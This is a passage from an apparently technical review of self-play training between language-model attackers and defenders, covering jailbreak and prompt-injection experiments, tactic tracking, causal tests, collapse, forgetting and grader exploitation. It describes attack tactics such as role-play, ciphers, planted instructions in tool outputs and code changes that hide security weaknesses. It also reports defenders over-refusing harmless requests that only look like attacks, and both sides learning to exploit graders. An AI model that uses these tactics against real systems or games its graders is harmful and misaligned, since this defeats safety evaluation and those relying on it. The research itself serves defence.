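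Liu and colleagues also use perplexity as evidence that the attacks are new. Perplexity is e raised to the average negative log-probability of each token (a word or piece of a word), so it is high when a model predicts a text poorly. In the appendix, the untrained model's perplexity is 8.62 on its own attacks, 20.00 on attacks from self-play and 24.74 on attacks from self-play with chat training. The main text attributes the 8.62 to the attacker trained against a fixed defender, but the appendix table lists it for the untrained model and uses it as the baseline for the other differences. The comparison therefore shows that training changed the attacker's writing, but it doesn't show that a learning defender made the attacks more novel.

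Text can be surprising without containing a new tactic. In one example, an attacker turned a plain question about the rise of the Khmer Rouge into one about which "cryptic prophecy" had set off the Cambodian civil war. In the same table, diversity measured with embeddings was only 4% higher than for the untrained model, so self-play mostly preserved variety that was already there.

An attacker model may refuse to write an attack. Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up 25% of the attacker outputs they sampled from the second half of Llama 3.1-8B's training, but at most 0.11% for three Qwen models. Without a separate label for refusals, a labeller would have to assign tactics to the quarter of Llama outputs that contain none.

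### Variety beside success

Wen and colleagues object to studies that plot attacks as points on a map and treat a wider scatter as a sign of greater ability, because diversity alone doesn't show that an attacker is effective. Self-RedTeam's paper includes such maps. The objection is sound, since an attacker that wrote random text would score well on most measures of variety but never succeed.

Wen and colleagues use a cross-play matrix instead, which leaves out the tactics. Plotting each tactic's share beside its success rate covers both. Here are the invented attacker's results against the defender from the same checkpoint, with "other" attacks making up 10% throughout and succeeding 20% of the time:

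| Checkpoint | Role-play share | Role-play success | Cipher share | Cipher success | Overall ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% | 10% | 50% | 55% |
| 2 | 78% | 50% | 12% | 50% | 47% |
| 3 | 80% | 20% | 10% | 50% | 23% |
| 4 | 20% | 20% | 70% | 50% | 41% |
| 5 | 10% | 20% | 80% | 60% | 52% |
| 6 | 10% | 20% | 80% | 50% | 44% |

The overall ASR dips at checkpoint 3. Role-play has stopped working by then, but the attacker still uses it 80% of the time and changes tactics only afterwards. This fits Wallace and colleagues' explanation for the dips in GPT-Red's curve. If role-play's share had fallen while its success rate stayed at 60%, the attacker would have dropped a tactic that still worked.

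Success rates for rare tactics are imprecise, since a tactic used in 10% of 200 attacks is tried only 20 times. If the attacker has stopped using a tactic, developers can measure its success rate against later defenders only by replaying saved examples.

Many logs give tactics only for successful attacks. If developers also know each tactic's share of all attacks, they can recover its success rate:

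success rate of tactic k = overall ASR × (share of successes/share of attacks)

At the start of one of Tava's runs, fictional framing made up 6.9% of attacks but 18.4% of successes, so it worked 2.7 times as often as the average attack. In the other two runs, the ratios were 2.1 and 1.3. Fictional framing ended with its smallest share in the run where it started with the smallest advantage. Three runs are too few to establish a pattern, but the comparison shows why a table should list both shares side by side.

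An attacker can also lose most of its variety for a small gain in success rate. With a learning defender, attacks with the most common opening succeeded 62% of the time over updates 19 to 24, while the others succeeded 52% of the time. In updates 21 to 24, at most 17% of attacks used any other opening. A plot of variety alone would wrongly suggest that the attacker had run out of other attacks that worked.

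### Tracking the defender's tactics

Defenders have tactics too, and a single ASR hides them. Suppose an agent has to summarise some emails, and one email contains an attacker's instruction. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Finishes the summary | Doesn't finish the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys the planted instruction | Does both tasks | Abandons the user's task for the attacker's |
| Doesn't obey it | Ignores the planted text and carries on | Refuses or gives up |

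Both outcomes in the lower row count as failed attacks, but the user benefits only when the defender ignores the planted text and finishes the summary. A defender could shift from finishing the summary to giving up without any change in ASR. To track this shift, developers need to run the same saved attacks against every defender checkpoint and have a program or labeller record whether the defender obeyed the planted text and whether it finished the summary.

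In jailbreak tests, WildGuard's three decisions already provide most of the labels. The defender can refuse a harmful request, answer it harmlessly or give a harmful answer. It can also refuse a harmless request (over-refusal). Developers should test for over-refusal with harmless requests, both plain ones and ones that look like attacks, because a defender may treat the two differently.

MAGIC includes a defender that trained only on plain requests, with no attacker. Wen and colleagues found that it answered 99.6% of plain harmless requests but only 49.6% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. The model they started from had answered 99.2% of the jailbreak-style requests. The trained defender seems to have learned to refuse requests that look like attacks, which a test with only plain requests would have missed.

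The same tactic appeared in self-play. Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1-8B with and without private reasoning:

| Llama 3.1-8B defender | ASR on WildJailbreak | Answers plain harmless requests | Answers harmless requests that look like attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.5% | 92.4% | 98.4% |
| Self-play without private reasoning | 2.4% | 98.5% | 52.8% |
| Self-play with private reasoning | 14.0% | 96.7% | 85.2% |

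The defender without private reasoning has the lowest attack success rate (ASR) of the three, but it also refuses nearly half of the harmless requests that resemble attacks. Refusing requests because of their style therefore probably accounts for much of its low ASR.

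## How can one show that one side's change caused the other's?

In the invented run from the previous section, role-play had stopped working by checkpoint 3, and the attacker had switched to ciphers by checkpoint 4. Several explanations fit this sequence. The most obvious is that the defender learned to block role-play and the attacker reacted. The developers might instead have raised the attacker's learning rate at that point, or moved on to requests that suit ciphers better. The judge might also have changed. If a new version no longer counts answers to role-play as harmful, role-play's success rate falls and the attacker stops earning reward for it, even though the defender has learned nothing.

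Correlations can't separate these explanations, because any two quantities that change steadily during training will be correlated. In Tava's three runs, attacks became less varied as they became more successful, with rank correlations of −0.91, −0.84 and −0.86. But variety was about as strongly correlated with the number of updates completed (−0.89, −0.90 and −0.90).

Checking the order of events, freezing one side and branching a run give increasingly strong evidence that one side reacted to the other. Replaying old attacks shows only whether the defender had learned to block them.

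### Which change came first

If the attacker moved to ciphers before the defender began to resist role-play, the defender's resistance can't have caused the move. If the defender changed first, that is only weak evidence that its resistance caused the move, because a change of tasks might affect the defender first and the attacker later. Order is even less informative when the strategies cycle. In matching pennies, each side's changes follow the other's by a quarter of a cycle, so whichever change the log starts with looks like the cause.

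If each side were equally likely to change first, six independent runs would all show the same order about once in 32 times, so six runs is a sensible minimum. Several switches within one run are weaker evidence because they share a schedule.

Scheduled updates allow a better before-and-after test. Tava found that an attack was 13 or 14 percentage points more likely to succeed if the most similar attack on the same request in the previous round had succeeded. If an update teaches the defender to block recent successes, this advantage should shrink straight afterwards. It was 1.4 points larger after updates than between them, with a 95% interval from −2.6 to +5.3. In the run with a frozen defender, the same comparison of alternate rounds gave −1.2 points, which shows the size of difference to expect without an update. The updates therefore had no detectable effect on this advantage. Each update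 was only about 12 optimiser steps, so heavier defender training might have had an effect.

### Freezing one side

Freezing the defender while the attacker keeps training shows whether the attacker's shift depends on the defender's learning. If the attacker still shifts, the defender's learning wasn't necessary. If it doesn't, the defender's learning mattered, but the test doesn't show which of the defender's changes caused the shift.

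Tava's attackers lost variety whether the defender was learning or frozen, so a learning defender wasn't necessary for the loss, though it may have delayed it. The attacker with a frozen defender also became successful sooner, so Tava compared the two attackers at equal success. When 40–50% of attacks worked against the untrained defender, the attacker with a learning defender retained 93% of its original variety, and the one with a frozen defender retained 68%. Speed therefore matters but doesn't explain the whole gap. When an attacker with a learning defender had its learning rate halved, it lost a quarter of its variety by update 19 instead of update 16.

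Using the same random seed doesn't make two runs identical. The runs with learning and frozen defenders had the same seed and settings until the first defender update. Just before that update, one attacker's variety was at 92% of its original level and the other's at 107%. A rough formula for the number of runs needed in each group is

n ≈ 16σ²/δ²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs with the same settings and δ is the difference to detect. This gives an 80% chance of finding the difference at the usual 5% significance level. After 12 updates, four runs with learning defenders had retained 70%, 76%, 70% and 89% of their variety, a standard deviation of 9 points. The run with a frozen defender was 27 points below their average. To detect a gap that large, the formula gives two runs per group, and allowing for such small samples raises this to three or four. A gap of 10 points would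 need about 14. Bullwinkel and colleagues used three seeds for each variant of their method, which is enough to detect only differences of about three standard deviations reliably.

### CoDeL with each side frozen in turn

*CoDeL*, from September 2026, trains an agent to resist instructions planted in the tool outputs it reads. The attacker is a search procedure that keeps, for each task, a tree of places to insert an attack, attack methods and exact texts. GLM-5.2, a language model with fixed weights, writes new entries. The search tries 15 attacks per task in each round, favouring branches that have often succeeded and those where the agent took a long time to stray from its task. The tree keeps its records from earlier rounds, so the attacker can be slow to react to changes in the agent. For example, a branch with 12 successes in 20 attempts still has a recorded success rate of 30% after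 20 further failures.

The defender, a Qwen2.5-7B model, gets 2 points for a step that resists the attack and loses 8 for obeying it. It also gets 1.2 points for advancing the user's task and loses 2.5 for wasting a step. Acting on a tool output therefore scores 3.2 points if the output is harmless and −10.5 if it is an attack, while stopping scores −0.5 either way. Stopping has the higher expected score only if the chance of an attack is above 27%, which discourages the defender from refusing everything.

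The researchers then ran the contest with both sides learning and with each side fixed:

| Who learns | ASR at the start | ASR later |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 29.4% | 3.2% in the tenth round |
| Defender only | 40.4% | 4.5% within three rounds, then down to 0% |
| Attacker only | 27.3% | 66.2% |

The attacker more than doubled its success rate against a fixed defender, so it doesn't need a changing opponent to improve. When the defender also learned, the attacker's success rate fell to 3.2%. Since the search alone raises the rate, the defender's learning must have caused the fall. Both runs began with the same search and the same untrained defender, and their success rates differed by only 2 points at the start and 63 at the end.

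The defender's ASR fell fastest when the attacks were fixed, but this did not make it the better defender. Its curve shows how well it had learned one list of attacks. When both sides learn, each round brings new attacks, which the search picks partly because similar ones have worked. The defender then has to improve just to keep the ASR level. The two curves use different attacks, so only a common test can compare the defenders. On separate tasks from AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for planted instructions, the results were:

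| Defender trained against | ASR | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed safely under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks | 9.7% | 70.4% | 76.2% |
| A learning attacker | 4.2% | 77.9% | 83.1% |

The fixed attacks also came from AgentDojo, so the first defender should have had an advantage. Its failure rate had reached 0% in training, but it still failed on nearly one in ten test attacks.

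However, the comparison changes the kind of attack as well as whether the attacker learns. The fixed list's AgentDojo attacks mostly give a direct order, whereas the search looks for instructions disguised as part of the user's task. When the search kept learning but did not take into account how long the agent took to go off course, the final defender's ASR was 7.0%, so the kind of attack probably explains part of the benefit. A closer control would be to save the search's first-round attacks and use them throughout.

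The lowest figures are also uncertain. A human check of the judge on AgentDojo found that it had labelled two of 40 failed attacks as successes. That 5% error rate could by itself produce an ASR higher than 3.2% or 4.2%. *CoDeL* reports three repeats for its main comparison but does not give the number of seeds for its training curves. One full run takes about 14 hours on eight A100 processors and costs $20 in calls to the attacker model, so four runs of each of the three set-ups would take about a week on one machine.

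### Is a random opponent a fair control?

Hill (2025), in *Co-Evolving Complexity*, replaced one side with an opponent that acts at random. In the game, four defenders guard one end of a board with ten lanes. The attacker chooses the speed, health and weapons of its units and sends them down the lanes. It wins if a unit gets through or a defender dies.

Hill defined four tactics by rules that a program can check. The attacker flanks if it places units near both edges within two steps, and uses a tandem if it places units in the same lane on consecutive steps. Defenders spread out if they occupy four different lanes for at least five steps, and focus if at least three share a lane for two. The table shows the share of games with each tactic after 500 training games, averaged over 100 runs:

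| Who learns | Flanking | Tandem | Spreading | Focusing | Average game length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 94.0% | 98.2% | 92.6% | 81.4% | 83 steps |
| Attacker only | 13.7% | 21.2% | | | 14 steps |
| Defenders only | | | 13.2% | 9.3% | 216 steps |
| Neither | 10.3% | 6.7% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 19 steps |

A random opponent lacks skill as well as the ability to learn, so comparing random with learning opponents doesn't by itself establish Hill's conclusion that mutual adaptation produces the tactics. Random defenders lose within 14 steps, which gives the attacker little time or need for tactics. Game length doesn't explain the whole gap, since the attacker flanked 5.8 times per 100 steps against learning defenders and 1.3 times against random ones. The attacker with random opponents did learn something, since it used tandems about five times as often per step as an untrained attacker. The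 game lengths also suggest that Hill measured each learner against its own training opponent, so the attackers may have behaved differently partly because they faced different defenders in the test.

The experiment is good evidence that a capable opponent matters, but it doesn't show that the opponent has to adapt, because the control changes both the opponent's skill and whether it adapts. Running the experiment a hundred times makes luck an unlikely explanation but doesn't fix this problem. A trained but frozen opponent would be a fairer control. Better still, the attacker could train against a series of defender checkpoints saved from another run. That opponent would improve over time without reacting to this attacker, so any remaining difference in results would come from the defender's reaction.

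Hill also describes a cycle in which flanking leads to spreading, which leads to tandems and then to focusing. The table can't show that order, because by the end both attacking tactics appear in nearly every game. Hill's plot of rising and falling survival times is an illustration, not data from a single run.

### What comparisons across studies add

Zong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems*, collected studies that tested the same model with a fixed counterpart and with an evolving one. When a study had several baselines, they chose the one that differed mainly in whether the counterpart could change. They averaged the results within each study, because scores on different benchmarks can't be pooled. An evolving counterpart improved performance in most settings, and the gains shrank as training went on.

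This makes it less likely that the benefit in *CoDeL* is limited to one system, but the survey doesn't measure how often co-evolution helps. It could only include studies that reported both conditions, and researchers who propose a co-evolving system have a reason to publish comparisons that favour it. The survey also covers cooperating agents and adaptive tasks, not just attackers and defenders. MAGIC's mixed results, described earlier, show that a learning attacker can help on one safety test but not on another.

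The evidence that gains shrink is weaker, because Zong and colleagues left out training curves that never improved and read some values off published plots. The shaded band around their average curve shows how much the studies differ and is not a confidence interval. All the comparisons are of performance, so they can't show whether a change in one side's tactics caused a change in the other's.

### Branching a run from a checkpoint

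Branching tests one suspected cause. In the invented run, the developers would reload the attacker and its optimiser state from checkpoint 2 and make several copies. Half the copies would train against defender 2, which is still vulnerable to role-play, and half against defender 3, which blocks it. The developers would keep both defenders frozen and use the same requests, judge and learning rate for every copy. If only the copies facing defender 3 switch to ciphers, the difference between the defenders caused the switch.

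Defender 3 may differ in other ways, for instance by refusing more requests of every kind. A third group of attacker copies could therefore face a version of defender 2 that has trained for the same number of steps on attacks without role-play. Developers can also test whether the attacker's ciphers caused the defender to learn a cipher filter, by training copies of an earlier defender on the same stream of attacks, with and without the ciphers.

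*When Search Teaches Style* (2025), a study of AlphaZero-style self-play, used two checks worth copying. It compared its three groups before training and found that their answers differed on at most 3 of 271 familiar positions and 3 of 1,500 unfamiliar ones. It also kept the program that labelled correct moves separate from the code that changed the players' tactics, so the intervention could not affect the scoring. Similarly, whoever labels the attackers' tactics should not know which defender each copy faced.

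The number of copies needed depends on how much the tactics vary by chance. Across Tava's three earlier runs, the final share of fictional framing had a standard deviation of 17 points. With that much variation, detecting a 30-point difference takes about six copies in each group, a 20-point difference about 12 and a 10-point difference about 45. Copies from one checkpoint may vary less because they share a history. Their results also apply only to that point in that run, so a general claim needs branches from several independent runs. None of the language-model studies discussed here reports a training branch of this kind, and the explanation of GPT-Red's dips has not yet been tested with one.

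Reanalysing the old training log takes less compute than running a branch, but it can give the wrong answer. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) proves this for a learner that chooses between two options over two rounds. Suppose the learner picks the worse option, earns nothing and then moves towards the better one. On the fixed log, giving that failure less weight seems to improve the final learner. In a rerun, the learner would move away from the worse option more slowly and end up worse. The log can't show this because its later choices are fixed.

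Branching within a single episode takes much less compute because it needs no training. *CounterPlay* (2026), a study of simulated driving, restores every vehicle's state and memory, changes one driver's style, and uses the same random draws in each branch. Zhang and colleagues froze both sides in CoER and withheld information from the attacker in 1,187 cases. The attack success rate was 38.8% with full feedback and 29.6% when the attacker received neither the defender's actions nor its own past attempts. Withholding only the defender's latest behaviour gave 36.8%, a 2-point drop that could be chance if the samples were independent. These tests show whether an attacker uses the feedback it receives during an attack, but not why its policy changed over training.

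### Replaying old attacks on new defenders

The replay test suggested earlier for GPT-Red's dips runs the same attacks against the defenders from before and after a suspected change, so the attacker's learning can't explain a difference in the results. A change of tasks or a drifting judge can't explain it either, provided that one version of the judge scores all the replies together. If the success rate of role-play attacks falls from 60% to 20% while that of cipher attacks stays at 50%, the defender has learned something specific to those role-play attacks. If both rates fall, the defender may be refusing more in general.

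Replaying saved attacks against earlier and later defenders needs no new training runs. With 200 attacks on each defender, a fall in the attack success rate from 60% to 20% has a standard error of about 4.5 points. The later defender may have learned to recognise the saved wording and still be vulnerable to new role-play attacks, so the earlier attacker should also write some fresh ones. One run can show what that defender learned, but a claim about the training method needs several. Replay can't show that the attacker changed tactics because of the defender. Showing that requires branching the training run.

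Testing a defender on saved attacks can exaggerate its progress if only successful attacks were saved. *CoDeL* built a test set, LatentDojo, from 132 attack scenarios found while the defender was frozen, and kept only attacks that had succeeded. Its trained defender had a lower ASR on this set than the three other defences tested. That comparison is useful because the defender had not trained on these attacks. But an attack that works half the time can enter such a set after one success, and would then fail half the time when replayed against the same defender. Developers should therefore also rerun the saved attacks on the old defender, and compare the new defender's ASR with the old defender's ASR on that rerun instead of with 100%.

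## Why does co-evolution stall, collapse or forget, and what keeps it going?

Replaying old attacks can reveal that a defender has lost abilities as well as gained them. Besides this forgetting, a run can stall because one side always wins, narrow to a few tactics, or reward attacks that fool the grader. Sharing one set of weights between the two roles may also cause problems.

### When one side always wins

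The attacker learns from a group of attempts only if some succeed and others fail. If each of 16 attacks on a request succeeds with probability p, the chance that all 16 have the same result is

p¹⁶ + (1 − p)¹⁶

An attacker trained by comparing the success or failure of 16 attempts at a time learns nothing from a group in which all 16 have the same outcome. The chance of this is 1% at an attack success rate (ASR) of 25%, 44% at 5% and 85% at 1%. It is also 85% at an ASR of 99%, so an attacker that nearly always wins learns as little as one that nearly always loses.

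The average attack success rate (ASR) can hide this problem. In three co-training runs by Tava, about 25% of attacks succeeded. If every request had been equally hard throughout training, only about 1% of attacks would have given no learning signal, but 26% gave none. The gap probably arose because some requests were much harder than others and the success rate changed during training. It is more useful to record the share of groups with mixed results for each request. If that share falls towards zero while one side's reward approaches its maximum, training is about to stall.

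A stall on one side can spread to the other. Tava updates the defender only if at least four attacks have succeeded, so an attacker that stops winning also stops producing training data for the defender. In *Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026), an attacker model edits a program, making a useful change that also hides a security weakness, and a defender model reviews the change. The defender's reward kept rising after the attacker had stopped improving. The paper measures progress against an outside attacker and past opponents, because neither gets weaker when the current attacker stalls.

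Partial credit can restore some of the signal. Pahwa and colleagues base the attacker's reward on how confident four frozen defenders are in the right answer, so two changes that all four miss can still earn different rewards. A change that doesn't build or has no exploitable weakness earns nothing, so training starts only once the attacker produces valid results in at least 25% of attempts.

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, faced a similar problem with simulated wrestlers and footballers, which were unlikely to win by chance before they learned to walk. The researchers rewarded standing and moving at first, then reduced this reward to zero over roughly the first 10–15% of training. This helps both sides start learning, but it can't prevent one from becoming much stronger than the other later.

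### Collapse onto a few tactics

Even a small advantage for one tactic can lead to mode collapse. Suppose two framings succeed 60% and 50% of the time against a frozen defender. Under the replicator equation introduced earlier, the logarithm of the ratio between their shares grows by 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 per unit of time. Starting from an even split, the better framing reaches a 99% share after ln 99/0.1, or about 46 units of time. With an advantage of one percentage point, it still reaches 99% but takes ten times as long.

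Tava's records fit this explanation. In every recorded update, including the first, the successful attacks were more alike than the full set of attacks. The attacker was rewarded only for success, so each update made it more likely to write attacks like the successful ones. Tava also checked whether the limit of 512 attacks per update caused the collapse, and found that it had little effect. But none of the runs changed the reward, so they can't prove that the reward caused the collapse. A matching run with a reward for novelty would test this directly.

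The clearest signs of collapse are that the most common tactic's share rises and the effective number of tactics falls. A learning defender can slow the collapse by making the common tactic less rewarding, and several defenders can help more, as Wallace and colleagues found with GPT-Red.

Pahwa and colleagues report that a single attacker and defender settled on one strategy and then stopped learning, so they train populations of four attackers and four defenders. Every 50 rounds, a tournament removes the weakest member of a population and replaces it with a slightly altered copy of a survivor or a blend of two. A member's score combines its match results with a bonus for differing from its nearest peer. The bonus affects only which members survive, not the training reward, so the attacker can't earn reward just by writing unusual code.

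The population's members share one frozen model and differ only in small sets of added weights, so they need little extra memory. Running the code to check each attack takes the most computation. A population can still converge if its members begin alike and face the same opponents. Bansal and colleagues trained wrestlers in pools of three, and the pool's best humanoid clearly beat the best one trained alone. For four-legged "ants", the pool made little difference, perhaps because separate runs produced similar behaviour.

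Anne and colleagues keep variety by choosing opponents that pose different problems. After each generation, they play every promising strategy against the previous set of opponents and rank those opponents by how well it does against them. They group strategies with similar rankings and keep the best of each group. With 10 opponents and 20 promising strategies found against each, this takes 10 × 20 × 10 = 2,000 matches, and the next generation can't reuse most of the results.

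### Forgetting old opponents

A defender uses the same weights for all its defences. An update that teaches it to resist ciphers may weaken its resistance to role-play, and if no current attacker uses role-play, the defender's reward won't fall. In a cross-play matrix, this forgetting appears along an old attacker's row: the attack success rate drops as defenders learn to resist that attacker, then rises again against later defenders.

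The defender can forget how to counter old tactics without any visible cycling. If the attacker keeps finding new tactics and never returns to old ones, a log of its tactics will show steady invention but not the defender's forgetting. The usual remedy is to keep old opponents in training, and methods differ in how they choose those opponents.

### Latest opponent or a sample of the past

The simplest method trains each side against the other's latest version. Bansal and colleagues found that one side often got ahead early and the other could not recover. They then drew each opponent uniformly at random from versions δv to v, where v is the number of the latest version. A δ of 1 allows only the latest opponent, and a δ of 0 allows the whole history.

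They trained wrestlers with four values of δ and played the resulting agents against each other. The table gives each group's average win rate against the other three, with draws not counted as wins:

| Opponents during training | Humanoid | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Latest only | 25% | 34% |
| Most recent fifth | 40% | 36% |
| Most recent half | 63% | 36% |
| Whole history | 35% | 50% |

Training against only the latest opponent gave the worst results for both the humanoid and the ant, but the best range of opponents to train against differed between them. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps, so an agent learns little from matches against it, whereas an untrained ant is still a useful opponent in a small ring.

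Prioritised sampling avoids wasting matches on opponents that are too easy. Gavin and Bronz (2026), in *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained three simulated drones to catch a fourth. Each side plays half its games against the latest opponent and half against saved ones. If x is the learner's average score against a saved opponent, on a scale from 0 to 1, the chance of choosing that opponent is proportional to

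(1 − x)²

With scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 against three opponents, the learner meets them in about 1%, 23% and 76% of these games.

Pursuers trained only against the latest evader caught the strongest evader in 22.5% of trials, compared with 88.4% for pursuers trained with prioritised sampling of past evaders. The strongest evader came from the prioritised run, so the pursuers from that run had the advantage of familiarity. But familiarity can't explain the whole gap, because those pursuers also caught the evader from the latest-only run 93.3% of the time, while the pursuers trained alongside that evader caught it only 50.9% of the time. The experiment had no group that sampled past evaders evenly, so it doesn't show how much prioritising adds.

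The weighting can also bring back the problem of lost signal, because it favours opponents that the learner never beats. The pursuers still learned from such games because they lost reward for being far from the evader, but an attacker with only a success-or-failure reward would learn nothing from games it always loses.

### From fictitious play to leagues

In fictitious play, each player chooses the best response to the average of its opponent's past moves. Suppose the attacker in the three-tactic game has used role-play 50 times, ciphers 30 times and split requests 20 times. The defender guards against role-play because the attacker has used it most, and the attacker chooses whichever tactic the defender has guarded against least. Over time, both histories approach an even mix. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) traces the method and its convergence proof to 1951, but notes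 that the number of rounds needed can grow exponentially.

A neural network's past strategies are hard to average directly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) trains two networks for each player. One learns a best response, and the other learns to imitate a record of the best responses played so far. A simpler approach is to pick a random past version for each game. *Competing for pixels* (2024) explains that this is equivalent, on average, to playing the averaged strategy.

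Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), from *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), choose the mix of past opponents more deliberately. *Self-adaptive PSRO* (2024) describes each round in three steps. The algorithm first plays all the saved policies against each other and records the results in a table. It then uses the table to compute a mix for each side, such as the Nash equilibrium. Finally, it trains a new best response to each side's mix and adds it to the saved policies. Putting all the weight on the latest policy gives the latest-only method, and equal weights give a form of fictitious play.

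In the three-tactic game, the collection might start with role-play and the guard against it. The attacker's best response is a cipher, the defender then adds a cipher guard, and the attacker adds split requests. Once both sides have all three policies, the equilibrium is an even mix and no new policy improves on it. Real games have far more policies, and the computation grows quickly. Adding one policy to each side of a 20-by-20 table means filling 41 new cells, which takes 8,200 attempts at 200 per cell, and training two best responses. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) also points out that a mix computed from a limited collection may be a poor guide to which policies are missing, so a new policy may add little.

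DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level in StarCraft II in 2019, added learners trained only to find weaknesses. Its main agents trained against themselves and past members of a league, with more games against opponents that beat them. "Main exploiters" trained against the main agents, and "league exploiters" trained to find strategies that would beat the league as a whole. DeepMind saved copies of the exploiters in the league and regularly reset the exploiters still in training to an early version, so that they could find new weaknesses. An exploiter didn't have to play well in general, since a strategy that beat only the current main agent still exposed a weakness that further training could fix. In security training, the equivalent would be a new attacker that trains against the current defender and then joins the archive.

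| Method | Main cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Latest opponent only | Almost nothing extra | Forgetting, cycling, one side pulling ahead |
| Even sampling from history | Storage, and games against weak opponents | All the saved opponents may share a blind spot |
| Prioritised sampling | Up-to-date scores against every saved opponent | Too many games that the learner can't win |
| Fictitious play | Many rounds, and often a second network | Each new best response is still easy to exploit |
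| Policy-space response oracles | A full table of results and repeated training | Training may never find the missing tactic |
| League with exploiters | Several extra learners | Exploiters may get stuck on the same few weaknesses |

None of these methods corrects a faulty grader, and none removes interference between roles that share weights.

### Three methods on a wind farm

*Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (Quick, Nilsen and colleagues, 2026) compares three training methods on a simulated pair of wind turbines. The controller turns the turbines to increase their combined power, and the attacker falsifies the sensor readings. The controller's reward is its gain in power over turbines that simply face the wind, and the attacker's reward is the negative of that.

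The latest-only method trained each new controller against the newest attacker. The archive method trained it against all earlier attackers and random sensor noise, each equally often. The third method trained both sides at the same time. Quick and colleagues then tested the strongest controller from each method against the strongest attackers from all three.

The latest-only controller did best, with 7.9% more power than the baseline in its worst result. The other controllers' worst results included a 32% loss and, for a controller trained only on random noise, a 39% loss.

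This seems to contradict the evidence for training against past opponents, but the latest-only method also caused clear forgetting. The controller from round 6 could no longer handle random noise, and the one from round 9 could no longer handle accurate sensors. Quick and colleagues selected the winning controller, from round 7, because it did best on average against the attackers from its own method. Keeping the last checkpoint without testing might have produced a much worse controller. In most rounds, the archive method gave the best results with accurate sensors or random noise, though it too got worse with accurate sensors after round 8.

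Simultaneous training produced attackers that dominated their own controllers, but the strongest attacker in the cross-method comparison came from the latest-only method. Simultaneous training also ran one copy of the simulator at a time instead of six, so the timing of updates was not the only difference. Quick and colleagues warn that results vary so much between random seeds that a repeat would almost certainly give different results. The study gives stronger evidence that forgetting happens and that the choice of checkpoint matters than that any one method is best.

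### Replaying failures instead of opponents

An archive of old attackers takes up storage, and each attacker has to write new attacks. In *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) save individual failures instead. In their system, Safety Self-Play, one language model plays both attacker and defender, and a judge scores each reply from 1 (safe) to 5 (fully harmful). They convert the score into attacker and defender rewards that add up to one.

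If the attacker's reward is below 0.5, the system saves the harmful request so that the attacker can try again. If the defender's reward is below 0.5, it saves the attack. It then chooses which saved cases to replay by the priority

(1 − last reward) + √2 × √(ln N/(n + 1))

where N is the number of saved cases and n is how often the system has replayed this one. With 80 cases, a new one with a reward of 0.25 has a priority of about 3.7. A case with a reward of 0 that the system has already replayed nine times has a priority of only 1.9. New failures therefore come first, even if older ones are worse. Once a replayed case earns at least 0.5, the system deletes it.

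Wang and colleagues tested the defenders with six kinds of jailbreak. These are the average ASRs across the six:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3-8B | Mistral-8B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play without replay | 5.1% | 4.6% | 6.5% | 9.4% |
| Replay of randomly chosen cases | 4.2% | 4.0% | 5.6% | 8.4% |
| Replay by priority | 2.0% | 2.1% | 5.3% | 6.5% |

Without any defence, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 78%, so self-play alone accounts for most of the improvement. Replay helped all four models. Choosing cases by priority helped much less with Mistral, where random replay did slightly better on three of the six attacks. One Vicuna result is 5.1% in the main comparison and 10.1% in this one, so small differences should be read with caution.

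Wang and colleagues also argue that replay prevents forgetting, because without it the two reward curves mirror each other around 0.5. But the rewards for each live exchange always add up to one, so the curves would mirror each other with or without forgetting. Testing later defenders against earlier attacks would give better evidence.

Deleting solved cases saves computation but can hide forgetting. If the defender learns to resist an attack, loses that resistance 50 steps later and never faces the attack again, the system won't detect the loss. Keeping a small random sample of solved cases and occasionally testing the defender on them would catch much of this forgetting.

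### Attacks on the grader

Both sides can learn to exploit the grader, as the language models described earlier did, and simulated players do this too. When Bansal and colleagues kept rewarding basic movement throughout training, the simulated goalkeeper learned to stay upright but not to defend, and the kicker carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it. Gavin and Bronz found that their evader flew close to the arena walls because the pursuers avoided the walls. They added a penalty for this, and gave neither side a reward when its opponent crashed.

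In language-model training, the warning sign is an attack success rate (ASR) that rises under the training grader but not under an independent one. Unexpected changes in format or length are another reason to read the transcripts. Safety Self-Play's test results might not hold under an independent grader, because they use the same scoring scheme as its training reward.

Pahwa and colleagues replace the judge's opinion with a practical test wherever they can. The attacker's change has to build, pass the program's tests and complete its task, and a real exploit then has to work in an isolated copy, so the attacker earns nothing for code that only looks dangerous. In some tasks, the attacker has to write a harmless change instead, and earns reward if the defender wrongly flags it. Because the attacker writes both kinds, the defender can't succeed by flagging every change or by recognising code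 written by a model.

Running all this code is the slowest part of training. The checks cover only known kinds of weakness, at sites where the researchers have already confirmed that an exploit works. No such program can decide whether an answer about fraud is harmful, so for jailbreaks Pahwa and colleagues had to train with a classifier. They tested with a different judge, and the ASR fell from 36.0% to 4.6%. A drop under a second judge makes it less likely that the defender has only learned to satisfy the first, although two judges can make the same mistakes.

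### One set of weights for both roles

La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *The Attacker in the Mirror*, argue that a model playing both roles interferes with its own training. Let r be the defender's reward and −r the attacker's, and let π be the model's probability of writing a given text. The gradients for the two roles are

defender: g_D = E[r ∇ log π(reply | attack)]

attacker: g_A = −E[r ∇ log π(attack)]

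With shared weights, the update follows their sum:

g_D + g_A = E[r(∇ log π(reply | attack) − ∇ log π(attack))]

If the defence holds, r is positive, and the update makes the safe reply more likely and the attack less likely. If the attack works, r is negative, and the update makes the attack more likely and the harmful reply less likely.

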